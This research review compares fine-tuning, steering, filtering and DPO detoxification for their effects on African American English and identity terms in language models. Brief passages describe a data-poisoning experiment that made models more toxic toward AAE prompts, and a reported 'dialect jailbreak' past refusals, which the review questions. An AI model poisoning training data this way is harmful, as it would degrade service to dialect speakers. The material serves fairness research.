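In 2021, two teams tested whether detoxification makes a language model worse at handling dialects and identity terms. Xu and colleagues used GPT-2 medium, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 350 million weights. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained their own model with 1.4 billion weights. Both models are tiny by current standards, and neither was trained on human preferences as chatbots now are, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

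Xu and colleagues applied four methods to GPT-2: fine-tuning on non-toxic text, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering. All four relied on ratings from Civil Comments, a collection of news comments that Jigsaw used in one of its competitions. The researchers dropped disputed comments, so a comment could be excluded from the fine-tuning data if as few as 10% of its raters called it toxic.

Welbl and colleagues filtered training data instead of fine-tuning an existing model. They scored C4, a large collection of web pages, with Perspective API and trained new models only on pages that scored no higher than 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These cut-offs kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the pages. Only 0.6% of C4 scores 0.5 or more, meaning it is probably toxic, so the strictest filter discarded 78% of the pages to remove that small share. The team also tested PPLM and an output filter. With the output filter, the model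 wrote up to four continuations and returned the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did.

### How much worse the models predicted each kind of text

Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on fixed sets of tweets before and after detoxification. To compare dialects, they used AAE tweets paired with standard English versions with the same intent, taken from *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (Groenwold, Ou and colleagues, 2020). Xu and colleagues used Perspective to sort the pairs into toxic and harmless. They also gathered 1,000 harmless tweets that contained one of 26 words for minorities, such as "gay", "latina" or "muslims".

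The table gives the perplexities, with the increase over unmodified GPT-2 in brackets. WAE marks the standard English versions. The table omits output filtering because filtering leaves the underlying model's predictions unchanged.

| Test tweets | Unmodified GPT-2 | Fine-tuning | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, WAE | 70 | 222 (×3.2) | 160 (×2.3) | 202 (×2.9) |
| Harmless, WAE | 62 | 156 (×2.5) | 133 (×2.1) | 95 (×1.5) |
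| Harmless, AAE | 193 | 540 (×2.8) | 425 (×2.2) | 328 (×1.7) |
| Harmless, minority identity term | 129 | 425 (×3.3) | 555 (×4.3) | 384 (×3.0) |

All three methods raised perplexity at least as much on harmless tweets that mention a minority as on toxic tweets, whereas an ideal method would raise it only on the toxic ones. PPLM raised it 4.3-fold on the harmless tweets and 2.3-fold on the toxic ones.

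This probably understates the damage to identity terms, because the researchers used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from the sample. This filter also removed harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly flags, which a detoxified model may also handle worst. But the word list has no terms for majority groups, such as "Christian" or "straight", so the experiment doesn't show whether the models got worse at discussing minorities in particular or social groups in general.

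The evidence about AAE is weaker. Xu and colleagues call the increase in perplexity on AAE disproportionately large, and it is in absolute terms, since fine-tuning added 347 points for AAE and 94 for WAE. But unmodified GPT-2's perplexity was already 3.1 times as high on AAE as on WAE, and this ratio rose only to 3.5 with fine-tuning or GeDi and 3.2 with PPLM. The ratio is the fairer comparison because perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token), so multiplying two perplexities by the same factor adds the same loss to each. At these settings, detoxification harmed performance on both dialects almost equally.

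The best-known result from the study is that the ratio can reach almost 400. It comes from GeDi, which changes the probability of each possible next token to

p′(token) ∝ p(token) × q(non-toxic | text so far, token)^ω.

Here p is GPT-2's own probability, q is a second model's estimate of the probability that the text is non-toxic if it continues with that token, and ω sets the strength of the steering. In an example from *GeDi* (2020), GPT-2 completes "Do I look like I give a" with a curse word, while the guided model continues with "good impression?"

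As Xu and colleagues raised GeDi's steering strength, ω, from 0, the ratio of AAE to WAE perplexity went from 3.1 to 3.9, 11.1, 25.9 and 384.5. Because ω is an exponent, a steady disadvantage for AAE compounds as ω grows. The perplexity ratio grew more than a hundredfold, but the gap in loss per token grew about fivefold, from 1.1 to 6.0, which is still severe. At GeDi's default ω of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, so the researchers used 0.3 for the comparison in the table.

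GeDi reweights GPT-2's output without changing its hidden states. The figure of almost 400 therefore shows the effect of applying a biased toxicity classifier with increasing strength, and is not evidence about steering a model's internal representations. Xu and colleagues write that stronger detoxification widened the gap with every technique, but they published a curve only for GeDi.

Welbl and colleagues reported a "loss gap", which is a detoxified model's loss on a set of texts minus the original model's loss on the same texts. It measures how much worse detoxification made the model at predicting those texts, regardless of how well the original model did. They plotted these gaps only for the models trained on filtered data, so the results don't cover PPLM.

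The original model had a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on WAE tweets, which correspond to perplexities of about 252 and 118. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering the training data raised both losses, and consistently raised the loss on AAE more. On sentences from Wikipedia, the original model predicted those about female and male actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for those about women. Among four ethnic groups in the United States, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, followed by Asian, African and European Americans.

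Damage to a model may be greatest where the model is already weak, which could explain the result for AAE, since AAE makes up only 0.07% of the documents in C4. But the original model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other group, so weakness can't explain the result for them, and the filter itself is a more likely cause.

Another weakness of the dialect result is that the study did not pair its AAE and WAE tweets, and 27.9% of the AAE tweets scored above 0.5 on Perspective, compared with 15.4% of the WAE tweets. Filtering raises loss most on high-scoring text. With the strictest filter, loss rose by 0.9 on web pages that scored at least 0.5, but by only 0.17 on those below 0.1. Some of the extra loss on AAE must therefore come from tweets with high scores, and the loss gap does not separate the abusive tweets from those Perspective misjudged.

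### Why a small loss gap can hide a large bias

A large loss gap for one group is a sign of bias, but Welbl and colleagues showed that a small one is little reassurance. Suppose a model writes texts of 100 tokens, and one in ten mentions a female actor. A very biased output filter rejects 99% of those texts, accepts everything else, and has the model try again after each rejection. The share of accepted texts that mention a female actor is then

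(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.0011,

or about one in 900. The filter has almost erased these women from the output.

The loss hardly changes. Any particular text about a female actor is 90 times less likely than before, which adds ln 90 = 4.5 to the loss for the whole text. Over 100 tokens, that is 0.045 per token, which raises perplexity by less than 5%.

In general, if the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most

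−(ln ε) / n.

This holds however biased the classifier is. Even if ε is one in a hundred million, the limit for a text of 100 tokens is only 0.18. The measure is more sensitive for short texts. For a tweet of 20 tokens, the filter in the example would add 0.225 per token. For a filter that keeps the best of four continuations, Welbl and colleagues calculated that loss on the Wikipedia sentences could rise by at most 0.09 to 0.13, depending on the group. Those small and similar numbers are very weak evidence of how often the filtered model would mention each group.

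The problem also affects filtering of training data. A new model that learned perfectly from the filtered model's output would have the same bias and the same small loss gap.

An output filter applies its penalty once per text, while the steering methods PPLM and GeDi intervene at every token, so their penalties add up. Perplexity can therefore make filtering look much gentler than steering even when both suppress a topic equally.

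### What the detoxified models wrote

Both teams also had people read the output. Xu and colleagues gave each model the first half of each of 50 AAE tweets and 50 WAE tweets and had it add 30 tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each detoxified continuation with one from unmodified GPT-2. They chose which was less toxic, which was more fluent, which stayed closer to the topic and which better matched the style.

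All the methods reduced toxicity. Output filtering reduced it least, because GPT-2 rarely wrote a harmless continuation of a toxic prompt for the filter to choose. Most of the methods also lowered quality. Over 80% of the crowdworkers thought GeDi strayed further from the topic than GPT-2 did. Every method except fine-tuning reduced fluency.

Continuations were consistently worse after AAE prompts, especially at staying on topic. With GeDi, crowdworkers judged the detoxified continuation more on-topic only half as often for AAE prompts as for WAE prompts. One prompt describes confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. The WAE version ends "I told him I may be a virgin", and GPT-2 steered with PPLM continued "in order to get him to leave me alone". After the AAE version, it continued "in heaven and he was like, 'Oh you're from Michigan'".

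That pair also shows a flaw in the test. The AAE version has a form of the N-word where the WAE version has "this guy", so the model may have reacted to the word rather than the dialect. The test appears to use the tweet collection in which Harvey and colleagues found that the standard English versions were more formal and had fewer swearwords.

Xu and colleagues did not mention dialect in their instructions to the crowdworkers, and someone unfamiliar with AAE may struggle to judge whether a continuation fits. But the crowdworkers compared two continuations of the same prompt, so a general dislike of AAE prompts should have affected both equally.

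Welbl and colleagues found no such loss of quality. Their raters judged the output of every detoxified model about as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent as the original model's, with differences of at most 4 percentage points. The two findings are compatible because these raters scored each text by itself, which makes small differences harder to notice, and the prompts were ordinary web text rather than AAE. The researchers had also removed PPLM's most repetitive output before the rating.

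Welbl and colleagues did compare dialects for toxicity. They prompted the model with tweets, generated 25 continuations of each, and counted how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5 on Perspective. People also rated 100 continuations for each model and dialect. The human scores in the table run from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic), with standard errors in brackets.

| Model | Perspective, AAE prompts | Perspective, WAE prompts | Human score, AAE | Human score, WAE |
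|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Strictest training filter | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

By Perspective's scores, filtering reduced toxicity for both dialects, but the model remained more toxic after AAE prompts. The raters saw no clear difference between the dialects before or after filtering, which suggests that at least part of the gap comes from the classifier rather than from what the model wrote. The human samples are small, though, so they can rule out a large difference between the dialects but not a modest one. The columns also measure different things, since one reports the worst of 25 continuations and the other reports an average.

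The classifier also became less reliable as detoxification got stronger. When continuations from the strongly detoxified models scored above 0.75, raters considered most of them harmless. One described a beer with "a hint of spiciness" and scored 0.90. Many others mentioned a minority. Among outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% of those from the most heavily filtered model contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% of those from the original model. For "muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

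The share of high-scoring texts containing the word "gay" can rise even if the model uses the word no more often after filtering. Suppose the original model produces 1,000 high-scoring texts, 41 of them with the word. If filtering removes none of these but cuts the other 959 to 95, the share rises from about 4% to 30%. Filtering removes much of the real abuse, so the classifier's mistakes make up more of what is left.

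A researcher on Welbl and colleagues' team read 50 of these texts, chosen at random, and judged 34% to be toxic, 32% to be false alarms and 34% to be unclear. Still, a developer who kept training the model to lower its toxicity score would increasingly be training it not to mention gay people.

### Whether steering did more harm than fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to the labels. All their methods learned from ratings in which African American English and identity terms are correlated with toxicity, and the three that change the model's predictions made it worse at predicting both the dialect and the terms. They say they tested several methods to show that no single technique was responsible.

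The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers never tried better labels. They also didn't fine-tune a model on a random mix of comments for comparison. GPT-2 would probably have become worse at predicting tweets after training on any news comments, toxic or not. The researchers acknowledge that this mismatch between news comments and tweets accounts for part of the increase in perplexity. AAE may be further from the style of news comments than WAE is, so the mismatch could also explain why fine-tuning had a slightly larger effect on AAE.

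Dividing each method's increase in perplexity by its increase on harmless WAE tweets removes the damage common to all tweets. A ratio of 1 means that the method raised perplexity on a kind of text as much as it did on harmless WAE tweets.

| Test tweets | Fine-tuning | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, WAE | 1.26 | 1.07 | 1.88 |
| Harmless, AAE | 1.11 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| Harmless, minority identity term | 1.31 | 2.01 | 1.94 |

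There is no sign that steering with PPLM was worse than fine-tuning for AAE, but there are signs that it was worse for tweets with identity terms. PPLM doubled the perplexity of these tweets relative to harmless WAE while barely singling out the toxic ones.

GeDi had nearly the same effect on identity terms as PPLM, though it doesn't change the model's hidden states. Both methods use a separate toxicity classifier at every token, while fine-tuning does not. The classifier may therefore matter more than whether the correction happens inside the model or at its output.

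The classifier's bias may not come only from its labels. *Plug and Play Language Models (2019)*, which introduced PPLM, reports that unmodified GPT-2 produced toxic text 12% of the time after the prompt "Jews", 10% after "Asians" and 8% after "Blacks". If GPT-2's hidden states already link these groups with abuse, a classifier trained on those states could learn the link even from perfect labels.

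Neither team adjusted the methods to reduce toxicity equally before measuring the damage, as a fair comparison would require. Xu and colleagues mostly used the settings from each method's original paper. Welbl and colleagues tuned PPLM for low toxicity while keeping it close to the original model's predictions, and it still removed less toxicity than the other methods. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

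| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

If PPLM also reduced toxicity less than fine-tuning did in the experiment on GPT-2, its effect on identity terms looks even worse, since a developer would have to apply it more strongly to get the same reduction. A later experiment points the same way. In *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) gave 175 prompts that mention a man or a woman, and copies with the gender swapped, to GPT-2 large and compared the perplexity of the continuations for the two genders.

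The difference was 5.50 without detoxification, 6.35 with fine-tuning and 10.46 with PPLM. Yet PPLM hardly reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, from 71.4% to 70.9%, while fine-tuning reduced it to 52.6%. PPLM therefore did more harm than fine-tuning for less benefit, at least at this setting and for gender.

The perplexity of the models' own writing can give a different impression from their perplexity on fixed tweets. When Yang and colleagues prompted the models with the paired tweets, fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the dialects. Perplexity fell from 60.2 to 51.4 after AAE prompts and rose from 26.6 to 38.2 after standard English prompts. The drop could reflect progress for AAE, but it could also occur if a model has lost the dialect and continues AAE prompts in standard English, which is easier to predict.

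Neither kind of perplexity shows whether a model is useful to someone. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.41 between the perplexity of individual sentences and people's ratings of them. How well a model predicts AAE tweets may also not indicate how well it answers questions written in AAE. Neither team tested such tasks in 2021 or tried steering with a single difference-in-means vector. PPLM recomputes its shift for every hidden state, so its results may not apply to the simpler method that developers use now.

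### Should a model use reclaimed slurs?

Some of the African American English that classifiers flag contains slurs that members of a group have reclaimed and use among themselves. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model should not write these words, even if flagging them is a mistake when a person writes them. They reason that a reclaimed slur is acceptable because of who is speaking, and a model has no identity, so it can't speak as a member of the group. On this view, a rater who marks such a word as toxic in a model's output isn't misreading a dialect.

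The researchers make this argument to defend their own study. Unlike Sap and colleagues, they had not told raters about dialect. They had also not told raters to apply the rule, and raters were unsure how to judge a reclaimed slur when the author was unknown or a machine.

The argument is persuasive for a chatbot that speaks in its own voice, because many users would find it strange or insulting for a company's software to address them with a reclaimed slur. It is less persuasive when a model writes on someone else's behalf, as when a novelist wants dialogue for a Black character or a gay user wants help editing a post to friends. Welbl and colleagues accept that their approach would be wrong for some applications.

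A more serious objection is that detoxification affects how a model interprets input as well as what it generates. A model that is worse at predicting reclaimed slurs may also misinterpret people who use them. Xu and colleagues warn that speakers of African American English might have to switch to White-aligned English to get good service, and that some might stop using such systems. The argument about a model's lack of identity doesn't justify these harms, because the person writing the prompt does have an identity.

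The argument also applies to only a few words. "Gay" and "Muslim" are not slurs, and most AAE contains none, yet the detoxified models got worse at text containing such identity terms and at text in AAE. Xu and colleagues give the example of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam. They argue that avoiding a group as a topic can add to the stigma it already faces.

A developer who accepts the rule could enforce it with an output filter that blocks specific words in the model's replies. The model could still process those words in prompts. Fine-tuning or steering the model away from everything that raters called toxic is a much less precise way to get the same result.

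## What experiments on newer models add to the comparison

None of the studies described here steers one copy of a model, fine-tunes another on the same toxicity labels, and compares how well each handles dialects and identity terms. Xu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment is still the closest to a direct test. Work since 2024 uses larger models and newer methods, but its evidence on this question is indirect. The studies that compare changes to activations with fine-tuning mostly report averages over all text, and the studies that test African American English (AAE) don't include steering.

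### Steering one behaviour changes others

A steering direction can have unintended effects on a model's behaviour. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) measured such side effects for five steering methods in three chat models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Three of the methods compute a difference in means. One projects it out at every layer, another moves activations to a typical baseline value along it, and the third adds it at one layer. The other two methods use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most.

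The researchers steered the models to refuse less, make fewer false statements and show less social bias, then tested them on 18 datasets. They did not steer for detoxification, and no dataset involved dialect. The test closest to toxicity, which they call explicit bias, measures whether a model agrees with hostile ToxiGen statements about a social group. A model that rejects such statements can still write abusive text. They tested implicit bias separately, with multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers.

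Siu and colleagues summarize the side effects in a number they call entanglement:

E = √( (1/n) Σ (y′ − y)² ).

Here y is the model's score on a dataset before steering, y′ is its score afterwards, and the sum covers the n datasets that measure something other than the intended behaviour. Squaring makes gains count as much as losses, so E measures the size of the changes but not their direction. E can also hide a serious loss on one dataset. If one of 16 datasets drops by 20 percentage points and the rest stay the same, E is √(0.2²/16), or 5 percentage points.

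Even when it worked, steering against social bias closed less than 20% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one, perhaps because the scores were already high. Reducing stereotyped answers in Qwen sometimes made it agree with more of the hostile statements.

Steering for other purposes also changed the bias scores, and the effects differed between models. Weakening refusals made Llama much more likely to endorse hostile statements but had a negligible effect on Qwen. Steering Llama to stay faithful to a document also made it far more biased, even when the steering applied only to prompts similar to those it was intended for.

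Steering against toxicity may therefore also change how a model treats particular groups. The study has no fine-tuned models for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether fine-tuning would do less harm. Siu and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning weakened fairness and preference training amplified political bias.

By default, the researchers rejected any steering setting that changed a model's next-token probabilities too much on a set of ordinary instructions. Without this check, the side effects of steering (entanglement) often more than doubled. A developer worried about dialect could run the same check on AAE text that its speakers consider harmless.

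### Costs measured on encyclopedia text

Two detoxification papers from 2026 compare representation-level methods with DPO. Duan and colleagues project a toxic subspace out of a model's weights. They reported the following results on three models besides Qwen3-8B, measuring toxicity as the average Detoxify score on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, projection | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, DPO | Perplexity, projection |
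|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.245 | 9.71 | 10.71 | 11.16 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.292 | 0.214 | 9.67 | 9.92 | 10.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 | 0.291 | 0.228 | 15.76 | 15.16 | 17.37 |

Projection reduced toxicity more than DPO in all three models, and it also raised perplexity more. Since the reductions differ, the table does not show which method would raise perplexity less at the same level of toxicity.

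Perplexity also doesn't show how well a model handles dialect, because the paper computes it on Wikipedia articles. Another of the paper's measures has the same limitation, since it compares a model's output with a Wikipedia text on the same subject. A model that had lost its ability to handle AAE could still do well on both.

In a small Qwen3 model, the words most closely tied to one layer's main toxic direction were mostly swearwords, but they included "kinda" and "gotta". Uppaal and colleagues' GPT-2 direction had similar casual words. The ranking by a list of bad words would not discard such a direction, since most of its top words are swearwords. Projecting it out probably also removes some of the model's informal English, and a lot of AAE on social media is informal.

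On Qwen3-8B, a method that does not change the model's representations worked about as well as projection. The model checked its answer for harm and generated another if necessary. This brought toxicity to 0.243, compared with 0.253 for projection, and hardly changed perplexity. The model's classification of harm could still be biased, but, as with an output filter, the bias would affect only the reply.

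The other paper comes closer to a fair test because its representation-level method and DPO learn from the same pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues add a small network, called a discriminator, that predicts from each token's hidden state whether the token belongs to a toxic or a harmless continuation. They train the language model to make the discriminator fail, while a second term in the training objective keeps the language model's predictions on the harmless continuations close to the original model's.

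On average, reducing toxicity did very little harm to general performance. In GPT-2 small, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.512 to 0.191, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 28.0 to 28.2. In Gemma-2B, toxicity fell from 0.486 to 0.215, compared with 0.244 for DPO. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 42.2% with either method, slightly above the original 41.8%.

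Biased pairs could still put a dialect at a disadvantage. If the toxic continuations contain more AAE than the harmless ones, the discriminator can use AAE as a clue to toxicity, and the model can defeat the discriminator by making AAE harder to recognize. The second term protects the dialect only if the harmless continuations contain some of it.

One of the paper's analyses is more reassuring. On a sample text, the method changed the hidden states of the toxic words a lot and those of neighbouring words very little, while DPO's changes were weaker and more spread out. If this pattern holds for other texts, the method might affect ordinary AAE fairly little but reclaimed slurs much more.

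Neither paper breaks down its main results by social group or dialect, so nobody can check these possibilities from the published averages. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues do acknowledge that the impact of preference optimization is "strongly determined by whose preferences are being optimized".

A high overall safety rate can hide a much higher failure rate for one group. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) tested DExperts, which adjusts GPT-2's next-word probabilities using two other models, one fine-tuned on harmless Jigsaw comments and one on toxic ones. On prompts from ToxiGen, which covers 13 minority groups, 98.5% of the output counted as safe. If the prompts were divided evenly among the groups and all the failures concerned a single group, that group's failure rate would be 19.5%.

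### How DPO lowers toxicity

Fine-tuning might seem gentler than steering because it spreads its effect over the whole network. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) examined this in GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B.

Each layer of these models has a block of neurons, and the block adds

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₖvₖ

to a token's hidden state. The vector vᵢ is what neuron i can write, and the number mᵢ is how strongly the text activates it. An earlier explanation held that DPO mainly silences a few neurons whose vectors point towards toxic words.

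To test that explanation, the researchers set the activations of the original model's 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. DPO had hardly changed the vectors, which had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their earlier versions. It had shifted activations throughout the network, by an average of 0.66% for most neurons in Llama and 16.7% in Mistral. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons contributed less in the toxic direction, and the rest contributed more.

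The helpful changes fall into four groups, depending on whether a neuron writes towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation is positive or negative. DPO lowers the activations of neurons that write towards toxicity and raises those of neurons that write away from it. Copying the changes in all four groups into the original model had about as much effect as DPO, or more.

Small changes to many neurons can add up to a large effect on dialect. If 100,000 neurons each move a hidden state a thousandth of a unit away from the dialect, together they move it 100 units. There is good evidence that DPO spreads its changes across many neurons, but the study measured their combined effect only along the toxicity direction.

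Yang and colleagues also turned their explanation into a method that needs no fine-tuning. They trained a linear classifier on Jigsaw comments and used its weights w as the toxic direction. Then they changed the activations of many neurons by 1%, which changes what each neuron writes by

−0.01 |mᵢ| sign(vᵢ · w) vᵢ.

Each of these changes pushes the hidden state away from w. If biased labels have tilted w towards a dialect, neurons that promote the dialect will more often count as toxic, so the method will have the same bias. Unlike a fixed steering vector, it pushes harder when the text activates those neurons, as text in the dialect may well do.

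The next table compares it with simple steering, which subtracts a multiple of w from the final hidden state, and with DPO. The scores are Detoxify averages on prompts chosen to provoke very toxic text.

| Model | Original | Simple steering | DPO | Small edits to 55% of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
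| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.216 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 0.125 |

DPO beat simple steering on every model, and the small edits matched or beat DPO. However, the edits reduced the overlap between the models' continuations and real Wikipedia text more than DPO did. Other ways of changing activations behave quite differently from a single steering vector, even when they use the same direction, so a finding about the vector's bias may not apply to them.

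Another weakness of the comparison with DPO, for this report's purposes, is that the methods learned from different data. The direction w comes from comments that Jigsaw's raters labelled, whereas DPO learned from 24,576 pairs generated from Wikipedia prompts. If one of the resulting models had handled AAE worse, the difference in data could have been the cause.

Another version needs no raters. It derives the toxic direction from five swearwords and the words "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". With 60% of neurons edited, it came close to DPO on GPT-2 and Llama and beat it on Gemma and Mistral, so much of what the classifier counts as toxicity on these prompts is apparently swearing. A list like this can't reproduce a rater's misreading of AAE grammar, but it treats politeness as the opposite of toxicity, which disadvantages people who swear among friends.

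### Harmlessness training and attitudes to AAE

Some researchers have studied dialect directly, though only in fine-tuned models. Hofmann and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences had the strongest hidden biases against AAE speakers, but they tested finished commercial or open models, which differ in many ways besides preference training. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) therefore did the training themselves and measured bias before and after.

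They trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's collection of preferences for helpful and harmless answers, using DPO and two other methods, and repeated the DPO run on Mistral 7B. To measure bias, they showed the models a tweet in AAE or standard English and asked for a word to describe the person who wrote it. The association score of a trait such as "brilliant" is

q = average of log [ p(trait | AAE tweet) / p(trait | standard English version) ].

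A positive score means the model links the trait more strongly with AAE. Since the prompt never mentions race, the researchers call this covert bias. To measure overt bias, they replaced the tweets with words such as "Black" and "White".

The original Llama model associated AAE with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones. None of the training methods changed this pattern much, nor did using other preference datasets or training for three epochs (passes through the data) instead of one. Overt bias was easier to change than this pattern.

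With DPO, scores in the matched test rose by an average of 0.175, so a typical trait became 19% more likely after an AAE tweet relative to its standard English version. The rise was almost the same for every trait, good or bad, so it barely changed the differences between traits. The paper says that preference training can sometimes amplify covert bias, but the better-supported conclusion is that it mostly leaves it unchanged.

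The researchers also used GPT-3.5-Turbo to translate 74,806 examples of preference data into AAE, then trained Llama on the translations, either alone or mixed with the originals. The bias persisted, which suggests that adding more AAE to the training data would not be enough to remove it. However, this is a weak test because the AAE was a machine's imitation of the dialect, and the translated answers kept the original preferences.

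These results concern what a model assumes about a speaker, not whether it can follow or write AAE. The preference data covers helpfulness as well as harm, and the paired tweets are the ones Harvey and colleagues criticized. Still, the study weakens one argument for fine-tuning, because developers can't assume that harmlessness training removes a link between AAE and bad character that the model learned earlier. Preference training may add problems too, because reward models are less reliable on AAE-like text.

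Fine-tuning on some data can make a model treat a dialect differently. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, added a small proportion of harmful examples to otherwise ordinary training data for two small Llama models. The models' replies to AAE prompts became markedly more toxic, while replies to the same prompts in standard English changed comparatively little. The effect was stronger in the larger model.

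All the harmful examples used AAE prompts, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from fine-tuning, not what it tends to learn from normal data. The experiment also adds toxicity, whereas detoxification removes it. But the result fits the theory that the effect of fine-tuning, unlike that of a fixed steering vector, can depend on dialect.

### Stated identity and dialect in refusals

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) offers some evidence against the idea that safety training has taught models that AAE is toxic. If it had, one would expect models to refuse more requests from AAE speakers, but the paper reports something close to the opposite. Haq and Saldías asked two chat models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean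 man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no description and wrote the instruction in AAE, Singlish (a Singaporean variety of English) or standard English.

Qwen never refused, so the results come from Gemma alone. Stating a Black identity rather than a white one raised the probability of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points. Refusals were much rarer in the versions without a stated identity. The researchers call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets users past the model's safeguards.

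For AAE, the counts don't support that description. Almost 98% of the refusals were what the paper calls soft refusals, such as asking for the full prompt. They were distributed as follows, with shares that assume the same number of usable answers, about 2,200, in each condition.

| What the user wrote | Soft refusals | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" in the description, standard English | 630 | 29% |
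| "White" or "Singaporean" in the description, standard English (two conditions) | 848 | 19% |
| No description, AAE | 116 | 5% |
| No description, standard English | 95 | 4% |
| No description, Singlish | 16 | 1% |

The AAE instruction led to slightly more refusals than the standard English one. Most of the apparent benefit of dialect comes from leaving out the personal description, which made the model respond with confusion or caution whatever identity it stated. Only Singlish had fewer refusals than the standard English version without a description.

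AAE made little difference to refusals, while the word "Black" made a large one, which still complicates the idea that safety training always penalizes dialect. The 2021 experiments showed a similar pattern, with clearer damage to identity terms than to AAE. Haq and Saldías favour the explanation that safety training makes models react to words that name a group and largely ignore subtler signs of who is speaking. This is consistent with Barnhart and colleagues' finding that training changes overt bias more easily than covert bias.

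Dialect speakers may also get less protection from negative text. When the instruction was in AAE or Singlish rather than standard English, the models' answers were slightly more negative, relative to the Wikipedia text, about the people they described. The difference for AAE was only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some answers were just blunter, which many users would prefer. For example, they stated that a politician had gone to prison where others mentioned "legal trouble".

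In this study, a model's request for the rest of a prompt is a poor measure of caution about toxicity, especially when the prompt is an unfinished sentence. Only one instruction was in AAE ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), which the researchers wrote with a language model's help, and the sentence openings stayed in standard English. The researchers tested only finished models, so they can't attribute the differences to safety training or say how a steered model would behave.

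### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether steering amplifies rater bias more than fine-tuning does, a researcher would have to give both methods the same labelled texts. Otherwise, a difference in outcome could come from the raters. A preference method needs pairs, so the simplest design would use matched toxic and harmless texts for both methods.

Researchers should also match the methods on how much they reduce toxicity before comparing the damage, since a weak intervention will usually look less biased than a strong one. In-group raters have to judge that reduction, because a classifier that over-flags AAE would count avoiding the dialect as a reduction in toxicity.

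The test texts should include harmless AAE and harmless White-aligned English (WAE) with the same content, as well as sentences that mention minority and majority groups. For dialect, one could then compute

D = loss gap on AAE − loss gap on WAE,

where the loss gap is the rise in a model's loss after detoxification. A positive D means that detoxification harmed AAE more. As Welbl and colleagues showed, a small loss gap can hide a large bias in what a model writes, so the comparison also needs questions in AAE and a count of how often each model will discuss each group.

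Several strengths are necessary because the gap may grow faster for one method than for the other, as it did when Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength. A positive D can't be attributed entirely to the raters, since the model may already have linked AAE with toxicity. Repeating the experiment with labels from raters who know the dialect would show how much the original raters contributed. If D falls from 0.30 to 0.10 for steering and from 0.15 to 0.10 for fine-tuning, the original labels added 0.20 to the harm from steering and 0.05 to the harm from fine-tuning, and that difference would be amplification in the relevant sense.

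None of the recent studies meets all four requirements. "Main results" in the table means those outside the appendices.

| Study | Same labels for both kinds of method | Equal reduction, judged by in-group raters | Dialect or identity tests | Several strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | No, steering only | No | Identity only | Partly, with and without the safeguard |
| Yang and colleagues | No, different data | No | None in the main results | For the activation edits only |
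| Duan and colleagues | No, 500 pairs for projection and 2,000 for DPO | No | None in the main results | For projection only |
| Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues | Yes | No | None in the main results | No |
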